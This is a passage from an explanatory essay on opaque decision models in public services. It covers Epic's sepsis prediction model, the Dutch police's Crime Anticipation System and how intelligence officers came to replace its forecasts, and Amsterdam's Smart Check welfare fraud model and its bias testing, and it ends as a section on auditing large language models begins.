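The new model missed far fewer patients, although the two studies defined sepsis differently and the second included many healthier people. False alarms were as common as before, and only 11% of the new model's alerts would have been correct. Giving staff a reason with each alert might not help them identify the false ones, since heat maps did little to stop clinicians from following biased models.

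Dutta and colleagues conclude that the new model does not perform significantly worse when they count only scores from before clinicians recognised sepsis, but one of their own results contradicts this. Under the definition of sepsis they used to train the model, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they removed scores from after the first lactate order. The new model may therefore still depend partly on what doctors already suspect.

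Under that definition, called Sepsis-3, patients count as cases only if clinicians ordered both cultures and antibiotics. Neither study can therefore show whether the model would have identified patients whose infections clinicians overlooked.

As of August 2025, 731 hospitals in 95 organisations were using the new model, according to figures that Epic gave Wong and colleagues. More than 100 organisations were still using the original, four years after the Michigan study.

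### Trusting a model because it works

Some philosophers would say that hospitals needed better tests of the model rather than a better understanding of it. Alex John London made this case in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, while other treatments had convincing explanations but proved useless or harmful when researchers tested them. If regulators insist on explanations, they may favour a model with a plausible one over a model that saves more patients. London would rather they required careful tests for the specific task.

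Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argue in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021) that a doctor can be justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm reliably gives correct results. Evidence of reliability includes technical checks of the program, tests against real data, its record in use and the judgement of experts in the field. The doctor still has to decide what to do with the output.

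Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, points out that people already rely on reasoning they cannot follow. They leave their homes when meteorologists warn of a hurricane, and a patient would need something like a medical education to follow a doctor's reasoning completely. Ross argues that people want transparency mainly because it helps them judge whether a process deserves trust. If they can judge that another way, an opaque system may be acceptable, and refusing to use it may do more harm than using it.

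The sepsis model supports this argument. Administrators could read the original model's formula all along, but performance tests exposed its weakness. Epic then replaced this simple model with a more complex one that works better.

Proof of performance can replace knowledge of a model's weights, but somebody still has to understand its inputs and the setting where people use it. In the 2024 study, the same model had an AUC of 0.87, 0.62 or 0.47 on the same hospitalisations, and all three calculations were correct. To choose the one that mattered, the researchers had to know that the model used clinicians' orders and what those orders meant.

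The comparison with human experts also partly fails for the original model, because a colleague who gives a second opinion examines the patient herself, while the Epic score could rise because a doctor had ordered antibiotics. A doctor who took the higher score as confirmation would have been counting her own suspicion twice. People can check a hurricane forecast against the weather a few days later, but for years hospitals mostly had to rely on Epic's own claims about the model's accuracy.

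London's comparison with drugs sets a higher standard than an AUC. Researchers test a drug by comparing how many patients recover with and without it. The corresponding test of a sepsis model would compare patients whose doctors get alerts with patients whose doctors do not. Epic (2021) cites an independent study that linked its warning system to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. Cull and colleagues reported that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after one hospital introduced alerts based on the model. Dutta and colleagues warn, however, that staff may have started to diagnose milder cases.

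A mediocre model might still help if its alerts make staff look at a patient sooner. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) describes another supplier-built tool, for children in emergency departments, that was less accurate than the supplier had reported. After two departments introduced it, the average time to the first antibiotics still fell from 112 to 102 minutes. Deaths fell from 6% to 4% of sepsis cases, a difference that could be due to chance.

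### Which hospitals can do the testing

In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, Paige Nong and colleagues (2025) analyzed a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association. They report that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and that 79% of those had models from the company that supplied their record software. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested them for bias.

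Hospitals were more likely to run local tests if they built their own models, had high profit margins or belonged to a larger health system. Small, independent and poorer hospitals are therefore the most likely to use a model without checking it, probably because they cannot pay for analysts. It is also hard to judge the quality of the tests from the survey answers. A hospital that included every score up to discharge in its test and got an AUC of 0.87 could truthfully answer that it had checked the sepsis model for accuracy.

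Epic's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* describes a tool that lets every health system measure how well the sepsis model works on its own patients. The tool saves a hospital much of the programming, but the hospital still needs someone who can decide which definition of sepsis to use and which scores came too late to help.

The new model makes setup work at each hospital more important. Wong and colleagues had to set the threshold at 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia to catch 60% of sepsis cases, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. At Mass General Brigham, staff matched each input to the hospitals' own data and trained the model on about 250,000 visits.

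Epic recommends at least 35,000 visits for training, according to Patel and colleagues. Mass General Brigham's two smallest hospitals had a combined 11,215 visits in five and a half months. At that rate, one of them alone would need almost three years to collect enough. Together they had only 102 sepsis cases in that period, too few to measure accuracy precisely for any one group of patients. Small hospitals could pool their records or rely on tests at similar hospitals, but most published studies come from large academic centres.

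### The American disclosure rule

From January 2025, a US federal rule known as HTI-1 required makers of certified health record software to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supplied. These include the tool's purpose, its inputs, the data used to develop it, uses the developer warns against, and how the developer tested it for accuracy and fairness. The rule does not require developers to publish the tool's weights or meet a minimum level of accuracy. If nobody has tested a tool on data from elsewhere, the developer may say that no such test results are available.

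A hospital considering the original sepsis model could have learned from such a sheet that antibiotics were an input. But Epic says its customers could already see the inputs, so the rule would have made the most difference to clinicians who had never been shown them. The rule gives patients no new rights and provides no funding for anyone to read the sheet or test the tool.

In December 2025 the federal health department proposed to remove these disclosure requirements, as part of a larger cut in its rules for record software. Without the requirements, each hospital would have to negotiate for the information when it buys the software. A large university hospital could probably insist on it, but a small rural hospital has much less bargaining power and is less likely to run its own tests.

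## Crime forecasts in the Dutch police

The Dutch police built their own crime forecasting model, so no supplier could keep its formula from them. Even so, most people who used its forecasts could not find out what they were based on. Managers left the interpretation to a small group of intelligence officers, who eventually replaced the forecasts with their own advice without telling the managers.

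*Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (Waardenburg, 2021) describes how this happened at a police station in a large Dutch city. Waardenburg spent 565 hours observing the intelligence officers between October 2016 and April 2019, and did some of their work herself. She also held 33 interviews with data scientists, intelligence officers, police managers and patrol officers, and gave everyone a pseudonym. She later published the study with Marleen Huysman and Anastasia Sergeeva as *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*.

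### How the system made a forecast

National police leaders wanted the Crime Anticipation System (CAS) to show stations where and when to send patrols. They had their own data scientists write the program instead of buying PredPol, an American product. This way they did not have to share sensitive data and could control which data the model used. The data scientists left out information about individuals to prevent profiling.

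They divided the country into squares of 125 by 125 metres and described each square at two-week intervals over three years, which gave 76 lines of data per square. Each line contained 47 predictive variables, of which 19 described the population, such as the average house price and the number of one-parent households, and 28 described crime, such as the time since the last burglary. Each line also recorded whether the crime being predicted happened in that square in the following two weeks.

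CAS fitted a logistic regression to these lines to estimate the probability of a crime such as burglary in each square. Squares with a probability above a threshold appeared on a map as coloured blocks, darker for higher probabilities. Every week the software automatically collected new data, refitted the model and redrew the maps.

### Why a red square came without a reason

Waardenburg found that the logic of CAS was opaque in practice, even to the data scientists, although logistic regression usually counts as interpretable. She attributes the opacity to the automatic retraining, the size of the data set and the large number of forecasts.

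The intelligence officers saw only the map. They asked the data scientists for a tool that would show what had led to each forecast, and one officer said even the top three variables would help. The data scientists gave them the full list of variables but no reasons for particular forecasts, saying the model's mathematics was so complex that it was probably beyond human reasoning.

That is an exaggeration for a logistic regression. Suppose, using invented numbers, that every square starts at −5.0. A burglary in the square last week adds 1.4, burglaries in neighbouring squares add 0.6, and local house prices add 0.3. The total is −2.7, which gives a probability of 6.3%. Without last week's burglary, the probability would be 1.6%. A program could print these three contributions beside the red square.

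Some of the weights would be hard to interpret. Squares with many addresses also have many male and many female inhabitants, so the model can divide one effect among these variables almost arbitrarily, and may divide it differently after each update. A variable can also contribute heavily to a forecast without causing crime.

But even a rough breakdown would have helped an officer called Fred, who wanted to know whether a forecast came mainly from past crimes or from population data. He would suggest extra patrols if it came mainly from past crimes, but if it came mainly from population data, he would have the police warn residents and encourage them to improve their locks.

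The way the work was organised kept the officers from understanding CAS as much as the mathematics did. The data scientists worked in a different building, far from daily police work, and met the intelligence officers only about twice a year. They assumed the officers needed the maps but no technical knowledge. One data scientist, Dennis, had led the design. The team grew to about 20 people, but the others only maintained and updated CAS, and most also had other projects, so Dennis held most of the design expertise.

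### Messengers

Before CAS, the intelligence officers searched police databases on request, a low-status job that did not require them to interpret what they found. In 2015 the police tested CAS in five large cities. Evaluators from the Police Academy suggested that the intelligence officers should update the forecasts, add information about local crime and explain why a crime was likely, and the data scientists agreed.

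Waardenburg describes the officers' first role as that of messengers. Every week, an officer clicked through 168 selections, covering four types of crime in six four-hour blocks on each of seven days. Each time a coloured block appeared, the officer typed the forecast, such as a burglary in a particular neighbourhood on Monday between 12:00 and 16:00, into a Word document. One officer, Wendy, recalled that doing this properly took a day or two.

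At one management meeting, an officer called Eva admitted that she had been struggling to interpret the forecasts, so she had decided to take CAS "at face value" and present the complete list. The officers were afraid of leaving out a forecast that might come true, and they assumed that the managers knew what was behind the forecasts.

The managers found CAS complex and foreign to police work, and one told an intelligence officer, "You lost me at http." The forecast lists averaged 28 time slots and 56 locations, far more than a station could cover. Rudy, a manager, said he and his colleagues soon ignored forecasts that were too broad.

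### Interpreters

The officers then tried to learn more about the model and police work. Since the data scientists could not explain individual forecasts, the officers searched police records for explanations. For example, they wanted to know why CAS so often predicted burglaries in the morning. They noticed that people who come home to a burglary can only give the police a range of times, such as 08:00 to 18:00. The officers concluded that CAS counted such a burglary as happening at the start of the range.

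If the officers were right, the forecasts sent patrols out too early. A burglar who is equally likely to strike at any moment between 08:00 and 18:00 has a 40% chance of doing so before 12:00, a 40% chance between 12:00 and 16:00, and a 20% chance after that. Using the start of that period as the time of the crime assigns the whole burglary to the 08:00 to 12:00 block. The officers found this probable fault without seeing the model's weights, because they could read the reports behind the data.

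They suggested another way to calculate the times, but the data scientists replied that their own method was the only scientifically proven one. Another officer reported that CAS was predicting car break-ins in places where cars were not allowed. Dennis answered that the location was in fact a parking area. Complaints about CAS went to its designers, who defended the design, whereas at Digital an engineer had traced the cause of every complaint about XCON.

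The officers had more success learning about police work. They printed forecasts, sat down with patrol officers who knew the area, and asked about the locks, street lighting and residents. Managers told them to write as little as possible but be more concrete, for instance by naming suspects. The officers cut the report to five time slots and two locations, and added notes, for example that a neighbourhood was mostly student houses or had outdated locks.

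Some of the officers' changes worked against the design of CAS. The officers deleted burglary forecasts if there had been no burglaries the week before. This removed the forecasts most likely to give the police new information, and most of the remaining ones could have come from reading the previous week's reports.

The officers also added personal information to the forecasts, although the data scientists had kept it out of the model to prevent profiling. When CAS kept predicting crime in the same place, an officer called Joey checked whether one suspect was active there, so that he could add a name and a photograph. Managers received these details with the forecast.

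The managers liked the new reports. Burglaries in the station's area fell by 47% in a year, the station won a national award, and the managers gave CAS much of the credit. Waardenburg notes that burglaries could have fallen for other reasons, such as criminals switching to cybercrime. Without figures from similar areas that did not use CAS, the drop is weak evidence that the forecasts worked. The drop still raised the officers' standing, and managers gave them about 20 minutes at the start of regular management meetings to present their advice.

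### Curators

By this time the officers knew police work well and had given up on understanding CAS. Their department head, Rick, told them to use their own expertise because human intelligence was "by definition smarter than algorithmic systems". They asked the local IT staff for a simple Excel-based tool to store police reports, label them and look for patterns. It made no predictions, but the officers could see how it produced its results. It also calculated likely times from the whole period in which each crime could have happened, which avoided the fault they suspected in CAS.

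Waardenburg compares the officers in this last role to museum curators, who choose what the public sees. The officers first decided what the problem was and only then looked at CAS. Wendy said if the forecast agreed, they took it as support for their judgement. This hardly tested their judgement, since they had already stopped trusting CAS when it disagreed with them.

Their report shrank to a single slide. One such slide advised managers to have drivers tested for alcohol and drugs at certain locations on weekend nights because of recent disorderly behaviour, without mentioning where the advice came from. Rick had told his staff to keep the choice of tools away from the managers, who only needed a clear recommendation. The managers showed little interest in the evidence. They looked at their phones while officers explained the figures, then usually deployed patrols as the officers advised.

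### Advice that managers took for a forecast

The managers thought they were still following CAS. One of them, Harry, assumed that people who knew the system had thought about each recommendation, so it must have added value. Managers wrote in an email that they were placing a specialised team in an area for two weeks because of the burglary predictions. But Wendy told Waardenburg, "We don't refer to CAS anymore." The data scientists did not know this either and believed that the officers were making the forecasts meaningful to the police.

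*Hotspots and blind spots* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2018) reported a related effect while the fieldwork was still under way. Police officers increasingly believed that the algorithm's decisions were objective and better than human ones, although the recommendations they received depended largely on the intelligence officers' judgement.

The officers' own advice may well have been better than the forecasts. They used more sources than CAS, they knew the area, and they had probably corrected an error in the timing. Waardenburg did not compare their accuracy, and the station could not have either, because it did not record which recommendations came from CAS. The managers would credit the model for a fall in crime even though the officers had put it aside, and they would not know whether to question the model or the officers if crime rose.

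Managers in any organisation rely on their staff's judgement and don't usually ask what each recommendation is based on. But a manager who knows that a recommendation is a colleague's opinion can ask for the reasons and give it less weight if they are poor. The managers at this station had less reason to ask, because they believed that data scientists had already tested the method.

The people who gained influence never understood the model and at first knew little about police work. They later learned the police work, but no one could check their advice. Waardenburg recommends clear rules and close monitoring to keep people who translate a model's output from replacing it. She studied only one station closely, but she also attended regional and national meetings of intelligence officers. Towards the end of her fieldwork, officers from other stations also stressed the need to replace the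 forecasts.

### Explaining in both directions

Other organisations have managed opaque models better, according to Rinta-Kahila, Asadi Someh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability*. They studied three systems that give advice to staff:

| Organisation | What the system estimates | What users see |
|---|---|---|
| Australian state revenue office | Which taxpayers may fail to pay their land tax | A risk level in traffic-light colours, the taxpayer's history and reasons for the estimate |
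| Australian state hospital | Which patients in the emergency waiting room may develop sepsis | Patients at risk in colour, with the contributing factors one click away |
| American conglomerate | Whether a contractor's written policies meet safety standards | A result for each standard, its probability and the passages behind it |

All three organisations had data scientists and domain experts explain their work to each other. Tax staff taught the data scientists how the office collects debts. The project team told the tax staff that the office should not let the model send letters automatically, even if it gave a 90% probability of default.

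These projects also used knowledge brokers. At the hospital, the clinical director translated between clinicians and data scientists but wanted the two groups to be able to talk without help. The Dutch data scientists and police managers rarely spoke to each other, so the intelligence officers remained their only link.

The American company also let safety reviewers overrule the model and record a comment, which the data scientists used to retrain it. A similar function in CAS would have recorded the complaint about burglary times, even if Dennis rejected it. In a blind test of an early version, the model's output also revealed mistakes by the compliance manager who had written the criteria.

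One of the tax office's explanations covered only part of the model, a weakness Cynthia Rudin would recognise. The predictions combine a random forest with a neural network, but the data scientist showed only which inputs mattered most to the forest. If a taxpayer's high score came from the neural network, the staff may have been looking at the wrong reasons.

The evidence for these successes is also much thinner than Waardenburg's. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues held 15 interviews with 11 people, most of whom had built or managed the systems. They did not interview triage nurses or call-centre staff, and the sepsis system had only completed a pilot. A researcher who interviewed only data scientists and managers at the Dutch police would probably have heard that CAS was a success too. Waardenburg learned otherwise because she spent months beside the people who prepared the advice.

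Rinta-Kahila and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how the systems will perform in the long run. They also say their findings apply mainly to organisations with a say in how their AI system is developed, which excludes many that buy finished products.

### Limiting the model's role

An organisation can also accept that a model will stay opaque and restrict what the model can do. Asatiani, Malo and colleagues (2021), in *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence*, call this approach envelopment. The organisation limits the model's inputs, outputs and role, much as a factory fences off a robot. Aalto University's summary of the research, *How To Realize Efficiency From AI Without Compromising Control and Safety*, explains that the design has to cover people, processes and data flows as well as the software. Asatiani and colleagues base the approach on one organisation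 that used it successfully, so it is uncertain how well it would work elsewhere.

CAS already had several limits of this kind. It used no data on individuals, made forecasts only for squares on a map, and could only advise on where to send patrols. But these limits did not apply to the officers who rewrote its output, so they could add suspects and drop forecasts.

To close that gap, the station could have shown managers the original forecast next to the officers' advice, noting who made each change and why. This would have added a line or two to the slide. After a few months, the station could have counted how often the forecast and the advice had each been right. A patrol may prevent the burglary that CAS predicted, which would make a good forecast look wrong. The station could have avoided this problem by leaving a random selection of the predicted locations without extra patrols.

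### The end of CAS

The police began phasing out CAS on 1 December 2025, according to *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, an entry in the Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's public list of algorithms. The newspaper NRC later reported that the police had dropped it quietly. In response, a member of parliament asked in February 2026, among other things, whether CAS had lacked clear goals and measurable criteria for success (El Abassi (2026), in *Vragen van het lid El Abassi (DENK) aan de Minister van Justitie*).

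In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel ‘Politie stapte in stilte af van algoritme’*, the justice minister, Van Weel (2026), wrote that the results of prevention are hard to measure, without answering yes or no. He added that CAS had helped several police teams, but its exact operational value was unclear. The police had started to review their algorithms more strictly about a year and a half earlier. They found that CAS no longer met current standards and that fixing it would take more effort than it was worth.

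Van Weel also assured parliament that CAS had made forecasts about areas, never about people, and that the police always needed further information and human judgement before acting. This fairly describes the model's output, but at the station Waardenburg studied, the human judgement included adding suspects' names and photographs. The minister named two sources of data, crime reports and, until 2022, neighbourhood statistics. The Algorithm Register also lists the number of known suspects living near each square.

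The final version was much simpler than the one Waardenburg saw. For each type of crime, it used the number of incidents in and around a square over 12 weeks and the number of known suspects living nearby. From those two counts, intelligence officers could have seen why one square was red and the next was not. Staff at each police team's information hub still combined the forecasts with other information to make a recommendation to managers.

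The Dutch police still use other predictive models, according to the University of Oxford's *AI Justice Atlas Netherlands*. It quotes a Dutch law enforcement official who said in March 2026 that the police need to understand such systems and be able to explain them in court.

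## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

Between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam followed most of the advice that critics of secret or unreadable models give. It built an interpretable model, called Smart Check, to choose which welfare applications to investigate. It also asked outsiders to review the model, consulted welfare recipients and released the model to reporters. The city still abandoned Smart Check after trying it on nearly 1,600 real applications.

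### What Smart Check was for

Caseworkers in Amsterdam check every application for benefits and pass suspicious ones to the investigations department. Investigators can request bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit her home unannounced. They find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by the journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

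Amsterdam wanted software to take over the caseworkers' first check so that the city could investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping people out of debt, since anyone who is overpaid has to repay the excess. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

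Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of additive model in which a reader can look up each input's effect on a curve. Its 15 inputs included earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender and nationality, and tried to avoid inputs that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Smart Check gave each application a score and flagged those above 0.56.

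According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, when the model flagged an application, one employee would check whether it needed investigating, a second would investigate it, and a third would decide on the benefit. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project.

### Rotterdam's model

Rotterdam had built a much less readable model with the consultancy Accenture and used it from 2017 until suspending it in 2021. Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes the model's 500 decision trees and 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The city ranked its welfare recipients by score and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year.

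Reporters needed nearly two years to get Rotterdam's model and its code. The city refused to release the training data for privacy reasons but sent charts of the data in a web file, and the reporters found the individual records in the file's source code. They made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and ran both through the model. Since nothing else differed, any difference between a person's two scores came from gender.

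Their tests showed that the model gave higher scores to women, parents, young people and people who spoke poor Dutch, among others. Rotterdam's code included a script for checking whether some groups were over-represented among the high scores, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script. Feathers points out in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that the findings appeared six years after the model's introduction.

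The reporters could show that the model scored women higher than men, but not that it was wrong about women more often, because they had no data on its accuracy for each group. They eventually got that data for Amsterdam.

A committee convened by the Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit also examined the Rotterdam case and concluded that a city may use risk profiles to select recipients for review only under strict conditions (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023, *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*). One condition is that the city can explain its selection, and the committee considered boosted trees like Rotterdam's too complex for that. A model with 15 readable curves would come much closer to meeting this condition.

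### The welfare recipients' objections

Amsterdam presented Smart Check in the autumn of 2021 to its Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. City staff explained the inputs and the bias tests and answered questions, and two more meetings followed. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop.

The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, lists three objections from the council. The council thought that treating age as a sign of risk was discriminatory, that the city would process too much personal data to find a small number of irregularities, and that Amsterdam was using algorithms on its citizens without enough transparency or democratic control. In its letter, the council wrote that around 3% of applications were fraudulent and called the use of the algorithm "disproportionate".

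The developers could act on the first objection, and they removed age and reduced the number of inputs. But a fairer or more accurate model would still have searched everyone's data to find a few irregularities. To object to that, the members needed to know how rare fraud was and what an investigation is like for the person suspected, but they didn't need to understand statistics. One of them, Anke van der Vliet, recalled, "We wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?"

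The 3% figure is not enough to judge whether the model was proportionate, because the city was also looking for honest mistakes that could leave people in debt. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would have supported the idea, because its members felt too strongly about the benefits system. He may have been right, but their strong feelings do not weaken the argument about proportionality.

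Even the choice of inputs was open to dispute. Algorithm Audit's committee considered age acceptable for selecting which existing benefit recipients to review, but rejected postcodes and the number of children. It would also allow more profiling if cities used these reviews to help people correct their paperwork instead of treating them as suspects. Both groups therefore thought the purpose of an investigation mattered, and a bias test does not measure that.

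The Participation Council stopped working with the developers after about six months, and the city went ahead.

### Whom the first version wrongly flagged

In May 2022 the city's analysts tested the first version on applications from the previous year. Investigators re-examined the flagged applications to see which flags were right, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the error rates for people with and without Dutch nationality. For 1,000 people in each group, they work out as follows:

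| Result | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and worth investigating | 354 | 209 |
| Flagged, but not worth investigating | 177 | 137 |
| Not flagged, but worth investigating | 243 | 261 |
| Not flagged, and not worth investigating | 226 | 393 |

Amsterdam wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it had decided to compare the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. That share was 17.7% for the non-Dutch group and 13.7% for the Dutch group, so non-Dutch people were about 30% more likely to face a needless investigation.

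Other measures of bias give different results. Among people who were not worth investigating, the model flagged 177 of 403 in the non-Dutch group (44%) and 137 of 530 in the Dutch group (26%). But its flags were wrong less often for non-Dutch people (33%) than for Dutch people (40%), so by this measure the model was biased against the Dutch. As with COMPAS, the measures conflict because the share of people worth investigating differs between the two groups.

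The city's measure also understated the gap for people with nothing to investigate. If the analysts had reduced wrong flags in the non-Dutch group to 137 per 1,000 people, the same as in the Dutch group, the city would have called the model fair. But only 403 of every 1,000 non-Dutch people had nothing to investigate, so each of them would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch person with nothing to investigate.

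The gap was larger between non-Western and Western nationalities. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people in the non-Western group. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The analysts ran the same test on the caseworkers and found that they were also biased, but in the opposite direction. The caseworkers more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

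### Reweighting the training data

To correct the bias by nationality, the analysts changed how much each past investigation counted in training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of the 50 people with a Western nationality in the records were worth investigating, and 30 of the 50 with a non-Western one. A model trained on these records can improve its predictions by treating anything more common among non-Western applicants as suspicious, even if nationality is not one of its inputs.

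The analysts can remove this advantage by counting each of the 20 Western cases as 1.25 and each of the 30 non-Western cases as 0.83, so that each group contributes 25. Among people who were not worth investigating, they do the reverse, counting Western records for less and non-Western records for more, so that those groups balance too.

After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of the Western and non-Western groups. It was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in the city's internal tests.

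The analysts had not tried to correct any other bias. Among applicants with nothing to investigate, the model was already more likely to flag full-time parents than others, and reweighting widened the gap. The reporters later found this gap, which the city had missed because its bias analysis did not look at whether applicants had children.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model might treat migrants fairly on average but still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Such biases are hard to detect because each added characteristic multiplies the number of groups to check and leaves fewer people in each.

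### The live pilot

In 2023 the city piloted the reweighted model on new applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The pilot ran from April to July according to the Algorithm Register, but from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports.

The reporters found that the bias had reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. The city had built it to flag fewer people for investigation than caseworkers did, but it flagged more. It was also hardly better than caseworkers at identifying the people who should be investigated.

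The city's account is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms, while the test for bias was inconclusive. The journalists' accounts differ on whether caseworkers assessed the same applications in parallel with the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' check, which would mean that nobody could compare the two directly. The journalists published their code and data, so their results are easier to verify than the city's.

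The city's uncertainty about bias is understandable because the pilot was small. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 40 of the men. If the rate for women were 22% higher, it would wrongly flag 49 of them, and a difference of nine people could easily be due to chance. A 22% difference would be stronger evidence of bias if the model had wrongly flagged several times as many people.

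The model flagged too many people, probably because its threshold of 0.56, which the city could have raised, was too low for ordinary applicants. It had learned from people who were already under suspicion. More than half of them were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants.

The reversed bias is harder to explain. The analysts had balanced the groups in the records of past investigations, but that balance may not hold among all applicants. The measurements also depended on city staff, who judged which flags were right. If staff were quicker to find fault with one group's paperwork, the model would appear to make fewer mistakes about that group. The city admitted that its label "worth investigating" was open to interpretation.

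De Koning and others wanted to keep testing, perhaps for another 12 months, but he conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project for that reason in late November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. A pilot of this size could hardly have ruled out discrimination with certainty, and the caseworkers could not have met that standard either.

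### What the reporters could check

Lighthouse Reports asked Amsterdam for documents, code and data in January 2023, and the city complied at once. According to Lighthouse's *The Limits of Ethical AI*, data protection law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters wrote tests, city officials ran them on the real data, and the reporters received only the totals.

They got results for the model before and after reweighting, on three datasets, with applicants divided in eight ways, such as by gender or citizenship. This let them confirm the city's findings about migrants and men, apply fairness measures that the city had not chosen, and discover the bias against parents.

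The reporters had to trust the city, which could have returned false totals. They saw no sign that it had, and the results largely agreed with the city's internal reports. But the city could not recreate the original split between training and test records, and some results for the reweighted model differed from those in the city's bias report. So an outsider who has the model and the code may still be unable to repeat a test exactly if the developers kept no record of the data they used.

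Such access is still rare. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there are comparatively few independent evaluations of the AI systems governments use in welfare and employment.

### The case that openness worked

Supporters of Amsterdam's approach can argue that its testing worked, because the analysts found the first version's bias before it affected any applicant and the city stopped the second version after a few months. Rotterdam, by contrast, used its model for four years to choose whom to investigate. Amsterdam's experiment cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It also produced evidence of bias among caseworkers, which the city might otherwise never have looked for.

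The openness had gaps, however. Members of the city council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start. The Algorithm Register's entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use but does not include the pilot's results or the reason the city dropped it. The entry still states that Smart Check treats groups more equally than the existing process and assesses applications better than staff do.

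The city also abolished the Participation Council in January 2024. The only explanation in the municipality's published decision is that an evaluation had found that the council system was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). A later regulation provides for a new advisory council of benefit recipients and their organisations, and this council may also give unsolicited advice (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025).

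### The limits of a readable model

Critics can point out that the readable curves did not reveal the bias. A caseworker could see from a curve how the number of addresses affected the score, but not whether migrants had more addresses than other applicants, or whether past investigators had been too suspicious of them. The analysts found the bias by comparing errors between groups, which they could also have done with a black box. The asthma rule in the pneumonia data was easier to notice because asthma was itself one of the inputs.

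Better data might have helped more than a more readable model. Algorithm Audit's committee recommends that cities select some people for investigation at random, alongside those picked by experts or algorithms. Random selection would give a model examples of ordinary applicants and reduce its dependence on earlier suspicions. But it would mean investigating people nobody had reason to suspect.

None of this would have satisfied those who objected to Smart Check's purpose. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. Amnesty International wants governments to stop using risk-profiling algorithms now, ahead of a legal ban (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*). The facts of the pilot cannot settle this dispute, because even a fair and accurate Smart Check would have selected people for investigation by comparing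 them with others.

The second reading therefore explains the failure better, though the first is right that testing and openness limited the harm. Neither reading gives the city a reason to assume that caseworkers are fairer than the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, complained that the city had gone back to a process with its own biases. The city has promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

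Gemeente Amsterdam's *Raadsinformatiebrief Afdoening motie*, a 2024 draft letter to the city council, lists the existing safeguards. A second person checks every decision on an application, and staff can take a course on working without prejudice. The second person may catch a colleague's mistake, but neither would see a pattern across hundreds of applications. The draft also contains an unfinished note about possibly adding a reference to the analysis from the Smart Check pilot.

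Finding such a pattern requires counting the decisions, whether people or software made them. The UWV, the national benefits agency, counted its fraud unit's decisions and found that people with non-Dutch surnames were fined more often and more harshly. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames*, reports that journalists made the analysis public in October, when the agency's board had had it since December.

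## Audits of large language models

A caseworker could have looked through Smart Check's 15 curves in a morning, but a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, has billions of weights and no such curves to examine. It converts text into numbers, passes them through dozens of layers of arithmetic and calculates how likely each possible next word is. Then it picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Defendants could not question COMPAS, but anyone who can type can question a language model in plain language and get an answer within seconds.

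### Reading the weights

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a neural network computes from its weights and internal activity. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes the field's most ambitious hope as reading a network the way people read a computer program.

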